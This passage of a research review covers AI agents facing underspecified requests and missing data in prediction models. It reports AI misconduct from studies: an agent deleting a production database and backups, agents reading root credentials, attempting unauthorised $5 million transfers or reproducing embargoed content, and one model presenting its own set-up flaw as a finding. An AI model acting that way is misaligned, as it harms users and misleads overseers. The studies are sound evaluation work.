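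A broader test by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, covered job tasks in more than 50 industries. Popular language models scored below 25%, The College Fix reported in July (*‘Far from human level’*, 2026). The best score on the Remote Labor Index has more than doubled since July.

### How loosely defined is this work?

Brand and Burnham, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, argue that none of the three tests they reviewed comes close to a whole job. In each, the agent receives one fixed set of instructions and hands in one set of results. An office worker can ask colleagues what they want, show them a draft and revise it. Office workers must also consider their company's policies and plans, which these tasks leave out. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index simplify the work further by supplying exactly the material each task requires. Brand and Burnham therefore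 expect high scores to mean that people will delegate more pieces of their work and spend more time planning and checking, rather than be replaced by AI.

The way Mazeika and colleagues collected their projects supports this objection. The brief and files came from the professional who had already finished the job, so they contained enough information to complete it. The researchers excluded projects that required interaction with people, and they went back to freelancers when something was unclear or missing. If the original client had left out something important, somebody had probably found it out before any agent saw the brief. People had already structured much of the work, as they had for OpenAI's ten mathematical problems.

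So these projects are loosely defined mainly in that nobody can write a mechanical test of success for them. The rise to 41.3% is good evidence that AI is improving at work that people have to judge, but much weaker evidence about how it handles incomplete briefs. Researchers measure that more directly by removing information on purpose. The critic agent in the July tests doesn't change this, because it can detect when the work departs from the brief but has no way to find out what the client left out.

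The rise from 2.5% within about a year still shows that the low score was not a sign of some deep barrier, and many of the skills that helped with complete briefs should also help with incomplete ones. Researchers have also begun to address the complaint about single sets of instructions. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which agents work through simulated nine-hour days, with changing responsibilities and organisational rules but without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. The leaders' scores are surprisingly high given Brand and Burnham's argument. But a simulated company is simpler than a real one, because its designers had to decide what counted as a successful day.

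Epoch AI also tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Its staff graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. They say they would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. The 65% score isn't comparable to an automation rate, because somebody would still need to find and fix the parts that fell short.

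The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worse on tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a chart cluttered with far too much information. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities.

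This is closer to a direct test of whether loose definition causes trouble than anything in the Remote Labor Index, and the result goes the expected way. It is a small test, however, at one organisation. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining ones will make the models look worse than they are. A newer round in November included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again no model met the standard for an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

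The same organisation's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early results on another test, InnovationEval, that AI can't yet automate AI research. GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment suggests one possible reason. The model could run an experiment, but it mistook a flaw in its own set-up for a result.

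## What happens when a request leaves something out?

The briefs in the Remote Labor Index contained enough information to finish the job, but everyday requests often don't. For example, someone might tell an assistant to send the report to the team without saying which team or mentioning that two pages are confidential. A request is underspecified when it omits or leaves ambiguous something needed to do what the person wants. Unlike a gap in a historical record, the missing detail is usually easy to get, because the person who made the request knows it. An agent can guess the detail, look for clues or ask.

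### Removing one thing at a time

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much different omissions matter. It includes seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as transcribing audio or setting the permissions on a folder. The full version states the goal, the context and the restrictions. Each of the other six leaves out one of these or makes it ambiguous.

In one task, the full goal is to count the lines in a text file and submit the number. The ambiguous version asks the agent to pick "a suitable summary" of the file. When the goal is missing, the request gives only the file's location and a list of things not to touch. A request can also leave out context, which is what the agent needs to know to do the work, such as which of several sales records is authoritative. It can also leave out restrictions, which are limits on what the agent may open or change.

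Five models attempted every version: two from DeepSeek, two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series, and GLM-5.3. Each ran in four harnesses, which are programs that pass information to a model and carry out the actions it chooses. Each model made three attempts at each version in each harness, for a total of 20,160 runs, or 2,880 for each kind of request. A run succeeded if the agent finished the intended task without breaking any of the intended restrictions.

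| Request | Finished the task | Kept to the restrictions | Succeeded | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Ambiguous restrictions | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
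| Missing restrictions | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

When a request left out the goal or context, agents mostly failed to finish. When it left out the restrictions, they finished as often as with the full request, but every finished run broke a restriction. One task was to create a storage bucket, a container for files in the cloud. GLM-5.3, running in the Codex harness, created the bucket in all three runs with the full request and all three without the restrictions. In the runs without the restrictions, it also read an account profile and a packet of root credentials, which normally give full control of a system.

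The 0% is less damning than it looks because Huang and colleagues scored the agents against restrictions the agents had never seen. In a meeting-scheduling task, the full request forbids opening protected profiles and validation packets. The version without restrictions drops this rule and also tells the agent to use any validation material "that appears useful". A new employee with those instructions would probably open the packet too. When the request did state the restrictions, agents kept to them in 98.7% of runs, so the experiment is good evidence only that agents rarely work out restrictions for themselves.

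Another reason the scores for missing goals are harsh is that nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly asked what to do with the file usually failed. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues gave each run in which the agent asked a question the average score of the same model and harness on the full request. Success with a missing goal then rises from 12.5% to 36.6%, above the 31.6% for an ambiguous goal. With missing restrictions it rises only to 3.2%, because the agents hardly ever asked. The estimate is generous, since it assumes complete answers and ignores any damage done before the agent asked.

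A missing goal would overtake an ambiguous one probably because a request with no goal is obviously incomplete, while a vague goal gives the agent something to act on. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for missing details. Replacing a detail with a phrase like "the file" often led to confident wrong assumptions, whereas deleting it could make the gap easier to spot.

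Stronger models than those tested existed when AM-Bench came out in October 2026. Huang and colleagues used one, GPT-6 Astra, to polish the paper's wording but didn't test it, so the best agents may well have done better. It's hard to guess how much better from scores on full requests, because the two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates on those but came fourth and fifth out of five on the average of the six incomplete versions.

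### Reports on a different question

An omission can also go unnoticed because the result looks fine. Deep research agents search the web and write long reports with citations. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines what people leave out of their requests to these agents. Three junior researchers used one for two weeks and reworded their questions until they were satisfied with the answers. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information that the original lacked. This was most often a limit on scope, such as a period or population (45% of the 176), followed by a precise technical term (37%) and a preference about the answer (33%).

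Wen and colleagues then removed the same sorts of information from questions in three existing tests and gave both versions to three agents. A judge model graded every report by how well it answered the original question. Removing all three sorts cut the agents' average scores by 60% to 65% on ResearchQA and by 26% to 53% on the other two tests.

The citations were about as good as before. The share of cited documents that supported the claims they were cited for went from 50% to 51% for the agent DR Tulu, and from 71% to 69% for GPT-5.4 with search tools. Neither change was statistically significant. So a careful reader checking the citations wouldn't discover the problem.

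One question was about treating bleeding after a tonsillectomy with an inhaled drug, tranexamic acid. When the tonsillectomy wasn't mentioned, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients coughing up blood from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Omitting information doesn't always lower the score. When Wen and colleagues replaced "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent" and "sodium hydroxide" with "a base", the agent still wrote about zeolites and sodium hydroxide, and its score went up.

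These scores have the same weakness as AM-Bench's 0%, because they measure a report against a question that the agent never received. Nothing in the shortened question suggests tonsils, so a person could have given the same answer without making a mistake. An agent can make its interpretation clear so that the reader can correct it, but these agents seldom did. When all three sorts of information were removed, the agents gave no indication that anything was missing in 48% to 93% of runs, depending on the agent and the test. They asked the user a question in at most 18% of runs.

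When agents stated an assumption and carried on, their scores usually fell further than when they noticed nothing missing. Wen and colleagues suggest that the gaps agents notice tend to be the serious ones, which seems plausible. Stating assumptions can still be useful, because the scores don't measure the time a reader saves by seeing on the first line that the report is about lungs.

### Act or hold back

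An agent could avoid wrong assumptions by asking about everything, but nobody would use it, so a fair test has to include requests that the agent should carry out without asking. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and abstain from the other, either by refusing or by asking for clarification. The tasks differ only by a single change to the request, the tools or the simulated environment, which makes going ahead a mistake. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. One that chooses at random between acting and abstaining can't average above 25%.

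Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, getting 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, models were right on 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those they shouldn't have. Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap between the two scores, at 91.7% and 43.6%. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at abstaining than at acting.

The models handled some reasons to stop much better than others. They got 67% of pairs right when the agent lacked a tool it needed, but only 28% when two pieces of evidence conflicted. In one task with conflicting evidence, the agent has to confirm that a document is the approved 2024 draft of a privacy law, but the file's data gives the version as 2024 and the official registry gives it as 2025.

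Agents were no more careful when a mistake would change something in the environment. When they should have abstained, their responses amounted to refusals in 63% of tasks that involved such a change and 62% of tasks that only involved reporting information. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million, one of them to a recipient named "IRS Tax Department", and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

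Liu and colleagues published these results in July 2026, and the newest models they tested were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, so the 59.5% no longer measures the best available models. The trend across generations is more informative. Newer Claude and Gemini models had improved mainly at abstaining, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek series had become better at acting and worse at abstaining, so progress in one skill evidently doesn't automatically bring progress in the other.

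### Why models guess

The simplest explanation for why models guess is that guessing scores well. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with only a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while declining earns zero. A guess never lowers the score, so the best policy is to answer every question. Kalai and colleagues made this argument in 2026. As *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) explains, tests that count only accuracy discourage models from abstaining and so encourage them to make things up.

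A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs 3, then a model with probability p of being right expects

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points from answering. This is positive only if p is above 0.75. At 60% confidence, answering loses 0.6 points on average, so the model should decline. In general, a penalty of k makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of k/(k + 1), which lets the people who design a test choose how cautious they want models to be. It works only if a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

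The same incentive can arise in reinforcement learning. For example, a programming task might leave out a detail, with an automatic checker grading the attempts and nobody to answer questions. If seven of eight attempts stop to ask about the detail and one guesses it correctly, only the guess passes. It gets an advantage of +2.65, while each question gets −0.38. Training then makes guessing more likely and asking less likely, even though asking was more sensible. If every training task is complete, the model never has a reason to ask.

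Sadi and colleagues tested whether models behave as this account predicts. They removed the main thing each question was about from 142 factual questions, so that one about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the shortened questions and answered the rest. Of those answers, 52.0% were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the full questions. Only 27 of 471 answers mentioned that something was missing or stated an assumption about it. About three quarters of all wrong answers, on full and shortened questions alike, contained no "I think" or "might", so the wording was little help in spotting the guesses.

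This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the experiment measured behaviour, not its cause. Training also can't fully explain the behaviour, because in AM-Bench, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked a question in 47.3% of incomplete runs in one harness and 3.0% in another, with the same weights.

AA-Omniscience, a test from the independent model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess at facts instead of declining to answer. The rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and ranges from 0% if it always declined to 100% if it always guessed.

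A model with a higher rate can still give fewer wrong answers overall. A model that knows 90 answers out of 100 and guesses wrong on 60% of the other ten makes six errors, while one that knows 40 and guesses wrong on 15% of the other 60 makes nine. Declining to state an unknown fact is also a different skill from noticing that a request leaves something out.

### When is a question worth asking?

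Suppose an agent thinks there is a 30% chance that it has misread a request. If it has, redoing the work will cost 10, in whatever units one likes, such as minutes of the user's time. Asking costs 1. Going ahead has an expected cost of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so asking wins. With these costs, a question pays whenever the chance of a misreading is above 10%. For a chance p, a cost R of redoing the work and a cost c of asking, the rule is to ask if

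p × R > c

The rule assumes that an answer will prevent the mistake. If it would do so only one time in five, asking saves 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 on average, which is less than the 1 lost by asking. The rule also assumes that the user would notice the mistake, but they might not, as with the tonsillectomy report. Looking for clues takes extra work too. In AM-Bench, agents with ambiguous context used about 69% more text per run than those with the full request, apparently because they spent longer comparing possible sources, and most still failed.

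A mistake can do far more harm than wasting the time it takes to redo the work. If a mistake would be 1,000 times as bad as being interrupted by a question, the agent should ask when there is more than a 0.1% chance of a misreading. In 2026, an agent that was reportedly working on a test version of PocketOS's system deleted the real database and its backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on it. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this incident in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* and report an experiment on 69 kinds of maintenance work, such as deleting old branches of a codebase. They wrote each instruction in 32 ways, varying how clear the action was, how clear its target was and how much damage a mistake could do.

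Agents acted on 65.5% of requests where a mistake would stay contained and 64.0% of those where it would spread to a shared or live system. By the rule above, the second figure should have been much lower. Unclear targets did the most harm. When the instruction named the exact target, 67.9% of agents' actions were correct and stayed within bounds. When the reference was vaguest, only 8.6% of actions met that standard, yet agents went ahead in 36% to 81% of those runs, depending on the model and harness. The models were fairly small or older, and Ji and colleagues had switched off the step where a person approves each command.

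Agents in this experiment asked for clarification more often as the target became vaguer, but did not consistently do so as the intended action became vaguer. Ji and colleagues propose that a missing target makes it obvious what to ask. An agent that can see four old branches can ask which one to delete, but a very vague instruction gives it nothing specific to ask about.

### Asking too much and too little

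To measure directly how much an agent's questions help, Pu and colleagues simulated a user who could answer them. They took tasks from three existing tests of agents and removed one or two details from each. The final set had 285 incomplete requests. The simulated user was a language model that knew the missing details, and they compared results with and without it. For some requests, agents could reliably work out the missing detail, so asking about everything would waste the user's time.

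Claude Opus 4.5 had solved all the original tasks in a set of 100 requests that involved using software tools. (Here a task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.) When details were missing, it solved 47%, and when it could ask about them, it solved 78%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gained 32 points from asking, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions. Pu and colleagues used a judge model to look for faults in the questions, and it found unnecessary ones in 38% of GPT-5.2's runs with questions. Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, failed to ask about something it should have in 31% of its runs with questions.

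Asking questions freely was the better policy on a set of programming tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and did not improve, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Sonnet 4.5 had less room to improve because it had already solved 79% of tasks without help, but it still finished 12 points behind GPT-5.2.

Agents adjust how often they ask questions when they are told how much of a burden asking is. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 in one experiment that the user was sitting with it and waiting to answer, and in another that the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. It asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. With no user to ask, it completed 39% of each task on average. This rose by 26 percentage points with the waiting user and by 17 with the busy one. The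 questions it dropped were on average worth less than the ones it kept, so it could tell to some extent which mattered. Combined with Ji and colleagues' results, this suggests that agents may respond better to being told the burden of asking than to having to infer the harm of a mistake. However, the two studies used different models and tasks, so nobody has tested this properly.

Simulated users make all of this easier than it would be in practice. They reply immediately, know exactly what is missing and never get annoyed. A real user might answer a different question from the one the agent asked, or add a new requirement halfway through the conversation.

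### Training agents to ask

If models learn to guess because of how they are scored, better scoring should teach them to ask questions instead. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to reward a question only when it helps. In its example, an agent is choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the user has to arrive would settle the choice, while asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but wouldn't help the agent choose.

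To find out what a question is worth, the training program stops at a point in the conversation and continues from there in two ways. In some continuations the agent first asks the question, and in others it carries on as it normally would. The simulated user has the same hidden goal each time. The value of the question is the difference between the average scores:

value of a question = average score after asking − average score after carrying on

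This is the ask-or-proceed calculation with measured results instead of guessed probabilities and penalties. Where the test specifies a penalty for each exchange, the scores include it. A small add-on model learns to predict the value of asking, and the agent asks only when the prediction is above zero. The same runs also train the agent. The program keeps remeasuring the value of asking because a question becomes more useful as the agent gets better at using the answer, and less useful as it gets better at managing without it.

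With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the method raised the score on a travel-planning test from 26.7% to 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative. On a test of judging whether a request lacks something important, it raised accuracy from 65.7% to 84.0%. Ordinary group relative policy optimization, which rewards only the final result, raised accuracy only to 66.1%. Most of the improvement on travel planning remained when the add-on model was switched off, so the agent itself had learned to ask better questions.

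Gains on some of the other tests were only a few points. On one set of requests with missing information, the trained agent resolved every missing detail in just 35% of cases. The method also has to replay the same conversation many times with the same user, which is possible only in simulation. The largest model in the study had 8 billion weights, so the result is encouraging for small models but leaves open how much a leading model would gain.

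Some evidence suggests that the larger part of the problem is getting models to act on what they have already noticed. In *Knowing but not showing* (2026), Su and Cardie found that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in AgentAbstain, where some tasks contain a reason to stop that appears only once the agent starts work. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent carried on after the result of one of its own actions had revealed the reason. In one case, GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, then reproduced the protected content.

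If models can already detect many gaps, changing the harness might achieve a lot without new training. Ji and colleagues found that one OpenAI model asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness, but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, a harness that isn't tied to one company. They suspect the difference arises because OpenAI's harness makes asking an explicit option, like any other tool, though they didn't test this separately.

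Neither remedy will do much when a request still looks complete after something is left out. Pu and colleagues give the example of a request to find all users between the ages of 18 and 34. Without the ages, it is still a clear and complete request to find all users. When they deleted details from office tasks, 18 of 233 requests became valid new tasks in this way. A request that is missing a restriction often looks complete too, which may be why agents in AM-Bench so rarely asked about restrictions. Huang and colleagues advise users to state restrictions before anything else. Ji and colleagues propose a safeguard outside the model for the most destructive commands, such as mass deletions. The operating system would intercept the command and either block it or wait for a person to confirm it.

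## What happens when the records leave something out?

A model that uses past records to predict whether someone will repay a loan usually can't ask for missing information, as an agent can when it is unsure which folder to delete. The missing fact may concern a person who never filled in the form, or an event that hasn't happened yet. The people who build such models have to judge what the missing information would have shown, and they can't always do that from the data they have.

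### Three kinds of gap

Statisticians classify missing data by its cause, following *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976). Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people, whose ages they already know, about their income, and some don't answer. The 500 people under 40 earn £20,000 on average and the other 500 average £40,000, so the true average is £30,000.

If a computer fault erases some answers about income by chance, the erased incomes are *missing completely at random*. The remaining answers are a smaller but fair sample, so their average is about right.

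Now suppose that 80% of the younger people answer but only 40% of the older ones, and that within each age group, answering has nothing to do with income. The 400 younger and 200 older people who answer earn about £26,700 on average, which is too low. The researchers can correct this by averaging each age group separately and giving the two groups equal weight, which brings the average back to £30,000. Gaps are called *missing at random* when the recorded facts fully account for their pattern, as age does here. The name is confusing because the gaps do follow a clear pattern.

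Finally, suppose older people with high incomes prefer to keep them private, so the average among older people who answer is only £34,000. The same repair now gives £27,000. Income is *missing not at random*, because the people who answered have different incomes from people of the same age who didn't.

The researchers would see the same answers if older people really did earn £34,000 on average and the gaps were harmless. As Carpenter and Smuk (2021) explain in *Missing data*, researchers can't definitively tell a repairable gap from an unrepairable one using the data alone, but they can try several plausible assumptions about the missing people and check whether their conclusion holds. This is called sensitivity analysis. Carpenter and Smuk cite a 2004 review of papers in four leading medical journals, which found that only 21% reported a sensitivity analysis. A later update found little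 progress.

Knowing why data are missing can help more than any calculation. In a combined analysis of five studies of sudden infant death, about 60% of the data lacked information on alcohol and drug use because three of the five research teams had decided at the design stage not to collect it. Within each study, the gap was therefore unrelated to whether a baby had died, and Carpenter and Smuk judge that analysing only the complete records was probably valid, though it wasted a lot of data.

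Some methodologists recommend using every available variable to correct for missing answers. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can create a bias where there was none. Suppose a survey asks about health. Poor health lowers people's incomes, while a demanding job raises them and leaves people too busy to answer. If health and type of job are unrelated, the people who answer are a fair sample. But among people on the same income, those in poor health are more likely to have a demanding job, because its higher pay offsets the income they lose through illness. They are therefore less likely to answer, and a correction based on income would make illness look rarer than it is. In a study of changes in sexual identity among Stockholm residents, Mathur and colleagues' method indicated that income should be left out, and including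 it pulled the estimated effects towards zero.

### The loans nobody made

Some gaps exist because of a decision that somebody made about the person. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, approves 600 and refuses 400:

| Applicants | Number | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| Refused | 400 | 80, if they had borrowed | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 110 | 11% |

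The lender's data contain only the "approved" row. They would be the same whether the refused applicants would have defaulted at 2% or 90%. Without further assumptions, the lender can say only that the default rate across all applicants lies between 3%, if none of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, and 43%, if all of them would have.

Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. A model trained on the 600 loans learns only about the sort of people the lender already trusted, just as Hogarth's personnel manager learned only about recruits. Testing the model on loans held back from training doesn't help, because those borrowers were also approved. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that such tests systematically misrepresent how accurate and fair lending models are for applicants as a whole. The same problem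 affects bail decisions, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further cases in medical testing, hiring and child welfare.

The repair used for the income survey worked because some older people did answer. If the lender refused everyone below a certain credit score, it has no loans to similar applicants to learn from. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail on selective labels even when the decision-maker saw nothing beyond the records. Decision-makers often do see more. For example, a loan officer may turn down someone who looks fine on paper but gives evasive answers in person, so approved applicants are safer than refused ones with the same paperwork. In such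 cases, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can give only a range for a model's performance. It gives an exact answer only by assuming that the recorded facts explain which outcomes are missing.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops the idea that differences between decision-makers can reveal some of the missing outcomes. Suppose two loan officers each receive 1,000 applications at random. The strict one approves 500, of whom 20 default, and the lenient one approves 800, of whom 56 default. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, the extra 300 borrowers account for 36 defaults, a rate of 12% that the strict officer's records alone could not show. But the calculation depends on both officers ranking applicants the same way, which is a strong assumption, and it provides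 no information about the 200 whom both would refuse.

A more direct remedy is to buy the missing labels. The lender could approve 40 of the 400 refused applicants at random and expect about eight defaults. That is affordable for small loans, but a court could hardly release defendants at random to improve its statistics. (Even complete labels help only if they are accurate and record the outcome that the lender actually cares about.)

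Researchers rarely find out what their missing data would have shown. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception, a Dutch project that predicted who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Among survey members whose outcomes were known, 22% had a child. When the researchers filled in missing outcomes from the population registers, the rate in their training data fell to 15%. People with missing outcomes were evidently much less likely to have had a child, so a model trained only on the others would have learned from a misleading sample.

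### The Fragile Families Challenge

A table with no gaps may still lack the information needed to predict what will happen to someone. The best-known test of this is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). It used data from a study of children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed the families when each child was born and again at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They had also questioned teachers, tested the children and visited their homes.

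The organisers gave participants 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. For half the families, they also provided six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's "grit" (a measure of perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the main carer had taken part in job training. Participants had to predict these outcomes for the other half. Nobody outside the study had seen those answers, so no team could adjust its model to fit them. Valid entries came from 160 teams.

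The organisers scored entries by R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from predicting the average every time:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the model) / (sum of squared errors of the average)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average has an R² of 0. The best entries scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.19 means that squared errors fell by 19%, so the typical error was only 10% smaller (√0.81 = 0.9).

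A simple model with four variables picked by an expert did almost as well as the best entries and beat many of the others. The variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, plus the outcome itself, or a close proxy, at age nine. Although the teams used very different methods, their predictions were closer to one another than the best ones were to the actual outcomes. They also tended to be wrong about the same families, especially those with children whose grades were unusually high or low.

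### More outcomes and more people

The Challenge is now nine years old and covered only six outcomes, so perhaps the organisers picked hard ones. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports predictions of 484 outcomes at age 15 from the same study, with up to 15,160 models trained for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average.

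Some outcomes were much easier to predict, with scores of 0.53 for household income and 0.62 for the child's height. But a model using only the child's sex and height percentile at age nine predicted height as well as the full procedure did. Across all outcomes, the full procedure's median gain over a model with one automatically chosen variable was 0.01.

That median doesn't measure how predictable lives are in general. The 484 outcomes include an interviewer's opinion of whether the home was dark inside, which would be hard to predict from any data. Scales that combine several answers had a median of 0.06, against 0.02 for other outcomes, probably because the quirks of single answers partly cancel out. Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and leave open whether newer ones, such as models pretrained on many different tables, would do better.

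The Dutch project had far more people to learn from. In a competition held in 2024, 147 researchers predicted births, some of them using government registers that cover the whole population. Because most people didn't have a child, Sivak and colleagues scored the models by F1, which combines the share of actual births that a model caught (recall) with the share of its predicted births that happened (precision):

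F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Records | People in training data | Recall | Precision | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 987 | 66% | 91% | 0.76 |
| Registers | about 4 million | 64% | 55% | 0.59 |

Births were more common in the survey sample, which raises the survey model's score, but that model also made smaller errors when both models predicted the same people. The winning models in both parts combined many decision trees, an established method. A language model that is now old scored 0.57 on the registers after being fine-tuned on life histories written out as text.

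Complex models seem to have helped more here than in the Challenge. The best scores were about three times that of a simple model based on age, sex, partner, education and existing children. Part of this gap may come from the scoring. The simple model predicted a birth only when its estimated probability was above 50%, which would rarely happen for an event that affects 15% of people. Several teams had tuned that threshold to raise their F1. On the survey, another simple model that used only people's answers about whether and when they wanted children scored 0.64, and just 38% of the entries beat it.

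### Why are lives hard to predict?

Researchers disagreed about what caused the Challenge's results. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) lists the main possible explanations: social scientists' understanding of children's development may be incomplete or wrong, the sample may have been too small for machine learning, or the outcomes may be inherently unpredictable. Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or the theories are missing important variables.

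Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, make the argument more precise by splitting the average squared error in two:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Suppose that among children with identical records, half get a grade average of 2.5 and half get 3.5. A model that correctly predicted their mean, 3.0, would still be off by 0.5 for every child, an irreducible squared error of 0.5² = 0.25. If a model trained on too few cases predicts 2.8 instead, it adds a learning error of 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.29. Training on more cases can remove only the 0.04. "Irreducible" means that nobody can reduce the error using these records, but recording another fact about the children might separate the two groups.

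Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the records lacked. They deliberately included many whose children had done much better or worse than the best Challenge model predicted. The person leading each interview didn't know the child's grades or the prediction.

Some causes arose too late to be in the records. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood, but after the age-nine survey her father died, her mother became depressed and she began to struggle at school. Charles usually did well at his online school, but during the term the survey covered he was working in the basement, where he played video games. His grade average was 1.75, while the prediction was 3.15. After his mother banned him from the basement, his grades recovered.

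Other facts existed early enough to inform the predictions, but the records omitted them or captured them only crudely. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities, and Lola's grades were higher than predicted. When surveyed at nine, Hennessey said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option available. That put her in the same category as children whose mothers were merely distant, though hers sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. Hennessey's grade average was 1.25, compared with a prediction of 2.71.

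These stories are persuasive, but they explain the grades after the fact. Plenty of children lose a father without dropping out of school, so it's unclear how much a record of every bereavement would improve predictions. The interviews didn't turn up a short list of extra questions that would have made a big difference. Adding many more questions also makes learning harder, because each one increases the number of patterns the model could fit. Even if all 12,942 variables had been yes-or-no answers, there would be far more possible combinations than people who have ever lived. With about 2,100 families to train on, learning error could have been substantial.

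The Dutch data provide a check on the small-sample explanation, at least for births. Accuracy on the registers barely improved once the sample exceeded about 100,000 people, so having too few cases wasn't the main problem there. Missing facts clearly mattered. When Sivak and colleagues retrained two survey models without people's stated intentions to have children, performance dropped substantially, and the other variables couldn't make up for the loss. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its F1 score from 0.63 to 0.68 on the people for whom both were available.

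Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the shortfall was due to chance. They simulated people whose age, partner and intentions fully determined whether they tried for a child, then used medical evidence to set each person's odds of conceiving, miscarrying or having contraception fail. Even a model with all the relevant facts scored only 0.86 to 0.94 on the simulated survey, depending on how many births came from failed contraception. The best score on the real data was 0.76, so biological luck explains some of the shortfall but leaves a sizeable gap. Other kinds of luck that the simulation left out, such as redundancies and break-ups, probably account for some of that gap. For births, unrecorded facts and chance both look more important than the number of cases. For the American teenagers, nobody has a dataset large enough to rule out the small sample as the explanation.

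### Formulas against experts

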